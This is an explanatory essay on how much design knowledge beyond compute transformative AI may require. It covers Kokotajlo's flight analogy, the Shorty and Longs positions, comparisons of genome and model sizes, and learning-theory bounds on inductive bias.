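# How much "special sauce" transformative AI requires, and what the answer implies for timelines

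## What "special sauce" means and how the question arose

AI forecasters disagree about how much remains to be invented before AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some think the main ingredients are already known: large neural networks, plenty of data, and a simple learning procedure with enough computation. If so, transformative AI should arrive soon after enough computation is available. Others think human intelligence depends on a great deal of structure that evolution put into the brain. In that case, engineers would have to rediscover or copy much of that structure, which could take decades.

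"Special sauce" is an informal name for the design knowledge, beyond more computation, data and model size, that somebody must supply or find before transformative AI is possible. Forecasters disagree about how much is needed. Those who think little is needed can estimate a date from when computers will be big enough, while those who think much is needed must also guess when people will make the necessary discoveries.

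### The terms of the dispute

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Large networks have billions of weights, whose values determine what the network does. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

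Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start with random initialisation: they fill the network with random numbers, so that it knows nothing before training. (Zeros would not do. Units that start out identical receive identical corrections, and never come to do different jobs.) A training program then runs the network on some examples, measures the error as a single number L, the loss, and calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

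w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step many times. Engineers call training end-to-end when one such procedure adjusts the whole system, from raw input to final output. Designers of older speech recognisers instead built separate parts for sounds, pronunciation and grammar, and wrote some of those parts by hand.

Even a learner that starts with random weights must favour some patterns over others, because infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of examples. Whatever makes it favour some patterns before it has seen the data is its inductive bias. A convolutional image network, for instance, slides the same small detectors over every part of the picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner, even though all the weights start out random. So both sides accept that something has to be built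 in, but they disagree about how much, and about whether engineers already have it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the best-known large network when this debate took shape in 2020 and 2021, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Writers on timelines often treat AGI and transformative AI as one target, but a system could change the world without matching people at everything.

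### From a list of variables to a single one

At the start of 2017, someone Alex Zhu deeply trusted put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50%. Zhu, a technology entrepreneur, left the start-up he had co-founded and spent three years asking people why they believed AGI would arrive when they thought it would. In *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*, published in 2020, he wrote that he doubted anyone knew the date. But certain background questions had kept coming up, and people would say that changing their mind about one of them would change their estimate a good deal.

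Zhu listed eight questions. How special are human brains among animal brains? Is the part of the brain that handles perception, thought and language made of uniform, general-purpose modules? Do innate abilities, such as a readiness to learn language, only help people learn faster what they could have learned anyway? Do the brains of mice and humans do the same thing at different scales? If so, what is the simplest brain that would work when scaled up? How close are engineers to reproducing even a simple brain? Does a small set of principles explain human cognition, as Newton's laws explain many kinds of motion, or is cognition too messy for that? Is general intelligence more like rockets, which people design better than evolution does, or more like immune systems, where evolution is well ahead?

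One commenter objected that every item on Zhu's list concerns the difficulty of the problem, and that the list omits the effort people will put into it, including investment, chip prices, regulation, military interest, and the chance of another funding slump. These factors affect when transformative AI arrives, but they don't determine what has to be discovered to build it. Zhu's questions overlap heavily on that point. Nearly all of them are about what evolution put into brains and whether a machine could do without it.

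Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Center on Long-Term Risk, January 2021) quotes a version of the question framed in terms of machine learning. It comes from a writer who posts as jylin04 and who spent two years on a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The "frequently debated crux", according to jylin04, is whether engineers can reach transformative AI by training a model end to end when "relatively few bits of information" are enough to describe it before training starts. The standard example is a network with random weights. To jylin04, OpenAI seemed to answer yes, while many academics, especially those with a background in neuroscience or cognitive science, expected that engineers would have to hard-code many inductive biases taken from the brain.

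Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center, named the problem "special sauce" and considered the amount required the biggest source of uncertainty about AI timelines. He restated jylin04's crux in terms of evolution. Evolution clearly put a lot of special sauce into humans, which took millions of generations of millions of individuals, and the question is how much of that engineers will need.

An unresolved argument gives the ranking some support. jylin04's *a review of the bio anchors report* (April 2022) critiqued the best-known attempt to forecast transformative AI from computation, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had drafted in 2020. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo described the hypothesis that the brain may use an architecture outside the space of current algorithms, one that people could fail to find even by imitating evolution with 10⁴⁴ FLOP. By his account, jylin04 gave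 this a probability of about 50% and Cotra about 10%, while he gave it 5% and thought that was generous. He could find no basis for the three numbers except different intuitions. Jylin04 accepted this description and concluded that, as long as the amount of special sauce is a free parameter, a person who thinks it is large will be more or less unmoved by any calculation about compute.

Forecasts have moved earlier since then, but the disagreement is essentially the same. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander calls that no longer plausible and puts the present range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He adds that most people who still give later dates expect the current paradigm for building AI to lead nowhere. In other words, they think an important part of the special sauce is still missing.

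### Shorty, Longs and the far end

Kokotajlo presents the range of positions as an argument between two invented characters. Shorty thinks that brains are giant neural networks and that the variables that matter are size and training time. By Shorty's estimate, the largest artificial network in early 2021 was a thousandth the size of a human brain, but networks were growing fast. Shorty therefore focuses on the human-lifetime milestone, when there is enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, and allowed that the milestone might be further off than it looked. Shorty expects many details to remain after the milestone, and expects people to work them out within a few years.

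Longs argues that nobody knows which variables matter. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the brain probably does something else. The brain also has chemistry inside its cells, many kinds of signalling molecule, and support cells called glia, none of which has an obvious place in a network of weights. Brains also seem to learn from much less experience, for reasons nobody understands. Longs points out that evolution needed billions of generations to work out the details. People may well work them out faster, but still too slowly for the milestone to be useful for forecasting.

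Longs sees three ways to find the missing design, each with different implications for timelines. Engineers could search as evolution did, by trying vast numbers of candidates, in which case the date would still depend on compute, but far more of it would be needed. They could have a brilliant new insight, but its timing can't be predicted. Or they could imitate the brain, which would have to wait for progress in neuroscience.

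A more extreme position than Longs's is that AI needs about as much special sauce as the brain contains. Kokotajlo doesn't name this position or write any lines for it. Even on this view, there seems to be a guaranteed route to transformative AI, since people could in principle copy a brain without understanding it. In *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, jylin04 doubts that this usefully limits how late transformative AI could arrive. When jylin04 wrote, researchers had long had the roundworm's wiring diagram but still could not simulate the worm.

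These positions differ partly because they concern different targets. Kokotajlo stresses that human-level AGI is only one kind of transformative AI, and that sufficiently powerful research and development tools would also count. The target in *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* is a system more competent than humans at any task humans can perform, which is at least as demanding and probably much more so. Two people could agree on all the neuroscience and still give different estimates of how much special sauce is needed, because one is asking about a research assistant and the other about a complete replacement for a person.

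Kokotajlo's essay defends Shorty by attacking some common arguments against it. Its positive evidence, which he calls weak, comes from the history of the aeroplane, where an engine's power-to-weight ratio corresponds to compute in AI.

### Three quantities under one name

The question "How much special sauce?" can refer to at least three quantities, and much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from switching between them.

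One meaning of "special sauce" is the amount of built-in information, or how long a description of the learner has to be before the learner has seen any data. This is what jylin04's "few bits" refers to. Another is the difficulty of discovery, which one might measure in years of research or in the number of designs people must try. The third is the tradeoff between knowledge and compute, or how far a bigger network and a longer training run can make up for a design that nobody has found.

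A small amount of information can be extremely hard to find. A random 128-bit key fits into sixteen bytes, but finding it by trying keys one at a time takes about 10³⁸ attempts. The same is true of computer programs. There are 2 to the power of 80,000 different ten-kilobyte strings, and knowing that one of them is the program you want doesn't help you find it. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type. He describes the file as the full algorithmic content of what is needed. Anyone can type it out in an afternoon, but it draws on thirty years of work by a whole field, including backpropagation (popularised in 1986), a training method called Adam (2014) and an architecture descended from the transformer (2017).

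The weights of a trained network contain an enormous amount of information, but no human had to discover any of it, because the training program found it automatically. If a missing ingredient of intelligence turned out to be large but learnable through training, it would hardly count as special sauce.

Jylin04's forecast shows how loosely the size of the missing piece is related to the difficulty of finding it. In *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*, Jylin04 doubts that the algorithms of the time would scale up to AGI and expects that new breakthroughs will be necessary, "the timelines for which seem basically impossible to predict". Jylin04 also puts a small weight on the idea that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs an algorithm simple enough for someone to reverse-engineer tomorrow. These views are compatible because the missing piece might be short, and people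 might find it next week or not for centuries. Jylin04's range for AGI accordingly runs from about 10 years to about 500, with the warning that the numbers are made up.

The exchange rate is the most contested of the three quantities. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways compute can substitute for ideas. People can use it to search, letting machines try out architectures and learning rules until something works. Or they can use it for larger models and longer training, which makes the problem easier because a clumsy design can succeed if it gets far more resources than a good one would need. Kokotajlo thinks the second is arguably more important. He uses flying machines as an analogy: if engines had been a hundred times stronger, many more designs would have flown and inventors would have found one sooner, although Leonardo da Vinci's still would not have worked.

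How well this carries over to AI depends on what is missing. If innate abilities are crutches for learning faster, as one of Zhu's questions suggests, then relatively little extra data and compute can replace them. But if some necessary operation is one that no network of the current type can carry out at any size, scaling won't help, and only a search or an insight will. The search can also fail. In the hypothesis that Kokotajlo and jylin04 discussed, people who try to rerun evolution either exclude the right design from their search or search so widely that they never reach it. The 10⁴⁴ FLOP in that discussion is about 3 × 10²⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

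In an appendix, Kokotajlo calls the special-sauce variable very similar to one of Cotra's, the amount of compute that would produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. They are similar only if enough compute could substitute for the missing idea. Otherwise, Cotra's variable has no finite value, even though the missing idea may be only a page long.

### Counting the bits

Built-in information is the only one of the three quantities that people can roughly estimate. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2 billion bits (about 775 megabytes). This is an upper limit on the information that genes can supply to a growing brain. Lillicrap and Kording, who work across AI and neuroscience, use nearly the same limit, six billion bits, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019).

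For machines, they point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Karpathy's 200 lines, at forty or fifty characters each, come to roughly ten kilobytes. After training, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

| What is counted | Approximate size | Compared with the genome |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal GPT training program | 10 kilobytes | 1/78,000 |
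| The human genome | 775 megabytes | 1 |
| GPT-3's trained weights | 350 gigabytes | 450 times |

The genome is better compared to the program that trains a neural network than to the network's weights, because it exists before its owner has learned anything. The weights correspond to the connections in an adult brain. Lillicrap and Kording make the same distinction between compact principles (architecture, learning rule, the error to reduce) and a mass of learned detail that may have no short description. In their example, three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can go in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go, and the networks that play it well are correspondingly large.

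"Relatively few bits" can specify a randomly initialised model, however large it is. Before training, GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights, which would have filled a 350-gigabyte file, but a random-number routine can regenerate them all from one short starting number.

The program is the right thing to compare with the genome, which is some 78,000 times as long at 775 megabytes. That difference leaves room for a great deal of special sauce in the brain, but it doesn't show that there is any. Most of the genome has no known connection with brains. Lillicrap and Kording describe it as hugely redundant and largely non-coding, with about 20,000 genes, most of which they think carry no information for the brain. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much information the non-coding parts carry. The amount of information the genome holds for the brain could therefore be far below 775 megabytes.

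The ten-kilobyte figure is too low, for a different reason. Karpathy's file needs no special libraries, but it does need Python, which is itself a large piece of software, and a model the size of GPT-3 also needs code to spread the work over thousands of chips. Karpathy says everything outside the file "is just efficiency". That is true of what the program computes, but without that efficiency a training run of that size would not finish within a human lifetime. The genome's size is an underestimate for a similar reason, since DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it.

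The 350 gigabytes overstate how much GPT-3 learned. According to *Do We Really Need Model Compression?* (2020), many weights in trained networks are close to zero, layers tend to learn similar functions, and a few bits per weight are often enough. At four bits per weight, GPT-3 would shrink to under 90 gigabytes, still more than a hundred times the size of the genome. Compression seems to have limits. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

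All three figures leave out the training data. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, over a terabyte of text, and people wrote nearly all of it. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in any working model comes from the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, but nobody is born knowing this. GPT-3's "world" was text written by people, whose brains had already sorted their experience into objects, causes, reasons and intentions. Some of what evolution built into people may therefore reach a language model through its training text, without anyone writing it into the program.

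## The argument from the history of flight

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that the brain's properties are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. People who expect transformative AI to take a long time often point out that the brain is complicated, that nobody fully understands it, and that it learns from little experience on very little energy. Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have produced brains like that whether or not AI is hard to build. He also uses the history of flight to support a more tentative claim, that the human-lifetime milestone is a reasonable anchor for forecasts.

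He moves Shorty and Longs to the late nineteenth century. Shorty says that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same. He thinks the key is how much power an engine gives for its weight, and that once engines match bird muscle, the remaining details should take a few years. Longs objects that birds flap, while the machines on the drawing board have propellers and fixed wings. He adds that air seeps between a bird's feathers, and that birds may feel small eddies and respond by instinct. Birds also soar long distances without moving their wings, and he says nobody knows how they do that or how they steer. Aeroplanes arrived even though most of what Longs says about birds was reasonable.

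### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo began with only a hunch that the power-to-weight ratio was the key variable. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect the power and weight of historical engines, mostly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows that engines improved over time and that powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

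Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or the weight of many engines, but Kokotajlo thinks the sample is representative because the sources would probably have mentioned an engine far ahead of its time. For many steam engines, the only available weight was that of the whole locomotive, so those points should be somewhat higher on the graph. The figure for birds comes from the muscles of a single species, but he says that doubling or halving it would leave the graph looking much the same.

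Engine weights from the period indicate roughly how far the date would move. Wilbur Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, includes an introduction by the society's president, Octave Chanute. Chanute said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier. By 1901 steam engines were down to 10 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines to between 12.5 and 15. Steam engines' power-to-weight ratio had therefore doubled about every six years, so a factor-of-two error about bird muscle would shift the date of parity by about six years. An error that size is minor for a historian of technology but important for a forecaster who wants to know what "a few years" means.

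Kokotajlo counts the graph as a successful prediction because he had the hunch before he had the data, and he deserves some credit for that. But he already knew when the aeroplane was invented, and he chose flight as his example knowing that it had turned out well for people like Shorty. A forecaster in 1880 would have had to pick the right variable without that knowledge.

### What held up the Wrights

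The Wrights thought the main obstacle to flight was control rather than engines. In the 1901 lecture, Wright treated wings and engines as largely solved problems and said that balance and steering remained. Compared with these, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". Nearly eight years before the lecture, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but its builders could not control it.

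The brothers therefore put off building an engine and practised on gliders, using gravity for power, as the engine designer Leonard Hobbs recounts in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. By 1901 Wilbur knew that several builders had made engines of about nine pounds per horsepower, half the weight their machine could tolerate. The brothers began work on their own engine shortly before Christmas 1902 and flew within a year. The aeronautical engineer Culick considers their greatest technical achievement to be three-axis control, which lets a pilot correct the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw by moving its surfaces.

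Their rival Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine. It weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and according to Google Arts & Culture, no engine had a better ratio until 1906. Yet his piloted Aerodrome failed both times he launched it in 1903. According to Monash University, he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the stresses in the structure. His small models had flown in 1896, and the curator Jakab told Smithsonian Magazine that Langley had simply scaled them up. If every length grows fourfold, the structure weighs sixty-four times as much, but each spar has only sixteen times the cross-section to carry the load. The Aerodrome also steered poorly. When pilots tested a modified version on a lake in 1914, it could not stay in the air with its original engine, so its wings and propellers were probably wasting much of the power.

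So a good power-to-weight ratio was not enough, and a design that worked at a small size could fail when enlarged. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade still holds, though. The Wrights flew nine days after Langley's second failure. The problem of control delayed flight by about ten years if we count from the 8,000-pound machine, but by only two or three if we count from the nine-pound engines that Wilbur mentioned.

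Better engines may have helped people solve the control problem only indirectly. In a later discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo said that people worked out control very quickly once the other variables were in place, but not before. Yet the Wrights worked out most of it on gliders, which have no engine. Chanute recalled that engineers who looked into flight used to give up quickly because no motor was light enough. On that reading, progress in engines made the missing insight worth looking for, but the insight was still necessary.

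### How compute can replace insight

For an aeroplane in steady, level flight, the tradeoff between power and good design is easy to write down:

P = W · v / (η · R)

P is the engine power needed, W the weight of the aircraft, v its speed, η the fraction of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful work, and R the ratio of lift to drag. An aircraft with half the lift-to-drag ratio and half the propeller efficiency needs four times the power, but it can still fly. The formula doesn't cover balance, though, and an aircraft with plenty of spare power can still tip over.

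Kokotajlo's own illustration ran into this problem. He imagined that with engines a hundred times as strong for their weight, someone could fly a simple U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. A commenter pointed out that the low centre of gravity would not help, because the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft and so nothing pulls it upright again. Kokotajlo added a correction and still thought the general point was sound, but he later wrote that the embarrassment had made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

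In AI, if a brain-sized network with a lifetime of training proves too difficult to get right, Kokotajlo suggests trying again with ten times the weights and ten times the training, which takes about a hundred times the compute, and repeating this as needed. As he understands the theory, a bigger network contains more small subnetworks that happen to start out close to something useful, and training picks out and strengthens them. He adds that a large enough network can represent practically any function. This guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

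Developers can also use compute to search through designs. AI is unusually well suited to this because candidates run on computers and a program can score many of their abilities automatically, whereas each new aeroplane had to be built and flown. But testing more candidates leaves less compute for each: if N candidates share compute C equally, each gets C/N. A thousand times the human-lifetime milestone would be enough to train a thousand brain-sized networks for the equivalent of one childhood each, which is not many designs if nobody knows where to look. A search as wide as evolution's would take far more compute. Cotra estimated about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which Kokotajlo put at 17 orders of magnitude beyond what was available in 2021.

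One commenter argued that if a thousand tries are enough, either the size of the networks has already made up for most of the special sauce, or there was never much of it to find. Kokotajlo agreed. A modest search can fill in the last details of a design that nearly works, but it can't save Shorty's argument if a large piece is missing. The commenter also distinguished compute that replaces ideas from compute that helps people test the ideas they have. The second kind does help, but how quickly depends on the researchers as well as the machines.

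### Why evolution would make brains complicated anyway

Kokotajlo gives five reasons to think that the human brain would look the same even if transformative AI needed only a fairly simple network, ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long.

A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and make childbirth even harder. Selection therefore favours clever modules and instincts that fit the same abilities into a smaller brain. It also favours animals that are born with some behaviour already in place and need little experience, since a childhood ten times as long would give predators far more chances to eat them before they reproduce.

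Evolution can also find such refinements with almost no extra resources, because millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations whether or not their brains need improving. The results tend to be hard for people to understand, even where a simple machine does the same job well. For example, flapping flight still lacks a comprehensive aerodynamic theory, more than a century after the first aeroplane.

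Kokotajlo's last reason is that most of the brain's complexity, including its instincts and many of its modules, may serve to give people the right goals and add little to what they can do. A blank-slate brain could be highly capable and still leave no descendants, because nothing would direct its abilities towards reproduction. An engineer would still have to give an AI suitable goals, but would have no reason to copy the ones evolution produced.

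The argument is easy to state in terms of probability. Let E be the observation that the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. Then:

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if AI needs much special sauce) / P(E if AI needs little)

If Kokotajlo is right, both probabilities are close to one, and the observation barely changes the odds. This removes an argument for long timelines but doesn't provide one for short timelines. In the discussion, Kokotajlo said the essay should change the minds only of people who had relied on the bad argument or had given the human-lifetime milestone almost no chance.

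The factor of ten is an important assumption. If a simple design needed a million times the brain's resources, the brain would still look the way it does, but the simple design would be useless for decades. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the essay's main point, noted that Cotra's report had compared evolved and engineered things and estimated, with many caveats, that evolution's advantage was roughly tenfold. That is close to Kokotajlo's number, but neither comparison could include general intelligence, because nobody had engineered it.

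Another commenter suspected that human-level intelligence is a harder problem than flight, because it evolved only once, while flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. That may be true, but an ability can also be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks, and large brains use a lot of energy.

### A test for missing properties

Kokotajlo rejects arguments that transformative AI must be far off because the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, that nobody knows how to give to a machine, and that evolution took a long time to produce. He says a sceptic has to show both that transformative AI needs X and that researchers won't find X soon after they have enough compute for large networks and long training.

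Aeroplanes did not need most of the abilities that puzzled people about birds, such as flapping, soaring, taking off from rough ground or using so little energy. They did need control, which failed as an argument for long timelines only because the Wrights solved it within a few years.

Kokotajlo applies the test to data efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. In the bad version of the argument, people learn from much less data than AI systems do, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled, so transformative AI must be far away. He answers that a bird as wasteful with energy as an aeroplane would probably die quickly, yet aeroplanes work fine.

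He then builds a better version, partly from Cotra's work. Some jobs, such as driving trucks or answering calls, produce plenty of data, but automating them would not transform the world. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design new chips. A slow learner in such a job would make many damaging mistakes, and changes in the world might make its skills obsolete by the time it had enough experience. So transformative AI probably needs to be data-efficient.

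The better version also gives reasons to expect a long wait. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn from less data. Larger networks need fewer examples, but the trend suggests they would still need more than people do after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Searching for a better learning method could take many generations of large populations, as it did in evolution. There is also no obvious reason why efficient learning should require a brain-sized network, so if researchers can't make small networks learn efficiently, more compute may not help much.

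Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up the claims because they would persuade him if true, had not checked them, and suspected some were false. He thought someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from birds' energy efficiency or their control in flight, and would have been wrong in both cases.

In the discussion he noticed a way to strengthen the sceptic's argument. Training compute is roughly proportional to network size multiplied by the amount of data, so a system that needs a thousand times as many examples takes about a thousand times as much compute to train, if the network is the same size. Even if transformative AI is possible without data efficiency in the long run, it may not be possible soon, because there won't be enough compute. The sceptic then only has to show that data efficiency is necessary in the near term, and most of the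 dispute is about how quickly researchers can improve it.

On that point the claim about decades of failure looks shaky. One commenter replied by citing EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, using fairly simple changes to earlier methods. Playing Atari games is much simpler than running a company, but the result suggests that the earlier lack of progress was a poor guide. The comparison with people is also complicated, because an adult who learns a new job in a month brings decades of experience to it. The fair comparison is with a network already trained extensively on other things.

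### Whether AI is like flight

The analogy with flight also assumes that size and training time matter in AI the way the power-to-weight ratio mattered in aviation. Kokotajlo admits in an appendix that he gave no argument for this. Engines and muscles do the same kind of work and can both be measured in horsepower per pound, but brains and neural networks have no such common unit. Nobody knows how many weights equal one connection between brain cells, or how much of a child's experience counts as one training example.

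Shah was happy to base the network's size on the brain's. For the length of training he preferred scaling laws, which are measured curves that show how a network's error falls as it gets larger and sees more data. They seemed to him more principled than the length of a human childhood. Kokotajlo objected that scaling laws are for dividing a fixed amount of compute between size and training, whereas evolution wasn't optimizing for compute, and a larger brain and a longer childhood had separate drawbacks. For all anyone knew, he said, a brain a thousandth of the size with ten times the training would be better. That is a fair objection to applying scaling laws to the brain, but it also counts against the human-lifetime milestone, which takes both its size and its training time from the same brain.

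Even with the right variables, flight is only one case. Kokotajlo wanted a more thorough study of attempts to build things with obvious counterparts in nature. He thought that if flight turned out to be typical, that would be strong evidence for short timelines.

A commenter offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. A useful reactor has to do much better than match the Sun, which produces very little power for its volume and makes up for that with its size. A Shorty of the 1950s might have missed this, naming temperature and pressure as the key variables and expecting power stations soon after machines matched the Sun on both.

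Fertiliser production is a closer parallel to flight. Some bacteria use a complicated enzyme to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Since 1913 factories have done the same with an iron catalyst, at several hundred degrees and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Heat and pressure made up for a much cruder catalyst, although chemists still had to test thousands of candidates to find a good one.

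The best counterexample from the discussion is a self-copying machine the size of a living cell. Engineers can make very small and precise things, and evolution has supplied countless working examples, yet nobody has built a useful one. The commenter who raised it imagined a printer that could place every atom in a cubic millimetre of matter exactly where its owner wanted. The owner would still not know where to put the atoms, and a thousand attempts would probably not help much. Kokotajlo suspected that this was not a true counterexample but said he knew too little about the field to be sure. He thought AI differed in Shorty's favour because researchers can test designs inside a computer and already have learning methods that improve with scale.

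## What learning theory says a learner must have built in

Learning theory is the mathematics of when a pattern found in examples will hold for new cases. It has proofs that bear on how much a learner has to assume before it sees any data, which an analogy with aeroplanes can't show. These proofs, however, concern idealised learners.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It sees three examples: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts about 288 quintillion rules that fit these examples. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but exactly one in nineteen of those rules sends it there, and the same share sends it to each of the other numbers. For example, the rule x + (x − 4)(x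 − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits all three examples and sends 0 to 9.

A learner that considers all rules equally likely therefore knows no more about 0 after seeing the examples than before. This is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes, so a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

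Researchers often cite the no free lunch theorem as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem gives no such reason, because it averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those are noise. Human brains couldn't learn anything from noise either. If you fill a file with random bits, the chance that some program at least ten bits shorter than the file could produce it is at most one in 512. Real data sets can be compressed by far more than ten bits.

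The theorem shows that a bias must be strong, meaning that it rules out or discounts nearly every possibility, but a strong bias can be very short to state. The example allows 19¹⁹ rules, of which only 361 have the form ax + b. Assuming that the rule has this form takes one line to write down and halves the number of possibilities about 72 times. Two examples are then enough to determine a and b. So the theorem is compatible with jylin04's idea that relatively few bits might be enough to describe a learner before training.

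### What a bias is worth in examples

A standard textbook bound shows how many examples a bias can save:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

H is the set of hypotheses the learner will consider, and |H| is its size. The error rate we will accept is ε, the acceptable chance of exceeding it is δ, and m is a number of examples guaranteed to be enough. The bound assumes that H is finite and doesn't depend on the data, that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as later tests, and that the learner picks a hypothesis from H that fits every example.

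The proof is short. A hypothesis that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of getting m independent examples all right, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets every example right is below |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), a learner choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses needs about 69,600 examples. If prior knowledge cuts the list to 2¹⁰⁰, the learner needs about 7,200. Prior knowledge can therefore substitute for data, with each halving of the list saving about 69 examples. But this works only if the right answer stays on the list, because no amount of data can restore a hypothesis that the designer ruled out by mistake.

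Because only the logarithm of |H| matters, choosing between designs takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, the winner's measured error rate would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error rate, though their formula gives 2.4. A hundred million is about 2²⁷, so the choice amounts to about 27 bits of design knowledge. The engineer would still have to train all 100 million models, and at least one would have to be good.

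### Why the bound fails for large networks

GPT-3's 350 gigabytes of weights allow 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion different settings. With the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 190 trillion examples, roughly 650 times the number of words and pieces of words GPT-3 was trained on. Text doesn't meet the formula's assumptions, since neighbouring words aren't independent and nobody can predict the next word 99% of the time. But the bound is little better on problems that do meet its assumptions.

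In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of labelled photographs and replaced the labels with random ones. Ordinary image networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, though this didn't help them with new pictures. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that the size of H can't account for the difference, because H is the same in both cases. The explanation also can't be that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of H, because training reached the random labellings too. Zhang's team also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions, and the networks did only slightly worse.

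All of this is consistent with the bound, which is a worst-case guarantee. Large networks do much better than the worst case, and theorists are still working out why. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about finding an explanation but accept that classical theory doesn't provide one.

### One preference for many problems

A better bound weights hypotheses instead of counting them. It replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight of hypothesis h before any data come in, and the weights sum to at most one. The counting version is the special case in which all weights are equal, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. A network that can represent almost any pattern may still learn from few examples, provided the pattern it settles on had a high weight.

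One candidate for the weights is a general preference for simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. If each extra bit of program halves the weight, a learner needs few examples to learn simple patterns and many to learn complicated ones, but no pattern is ruled out.

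Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. He illustrates it by fitting a curve with powers of x up to the fifteenth and a penalty that increases with the power. This curve did at least as well as a rigid curve and an unpenalised flexible one, on both small and large data sets. He argues that neural networks behave similarly, and that larger ones often have a stronger preference for simplicity. Researchers can partly check this by compressing a trained network and using the file size as an upper limit on its complexity. For one network with millions of weights, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, this method guaranteed with at least 95% probability that the error rate was at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

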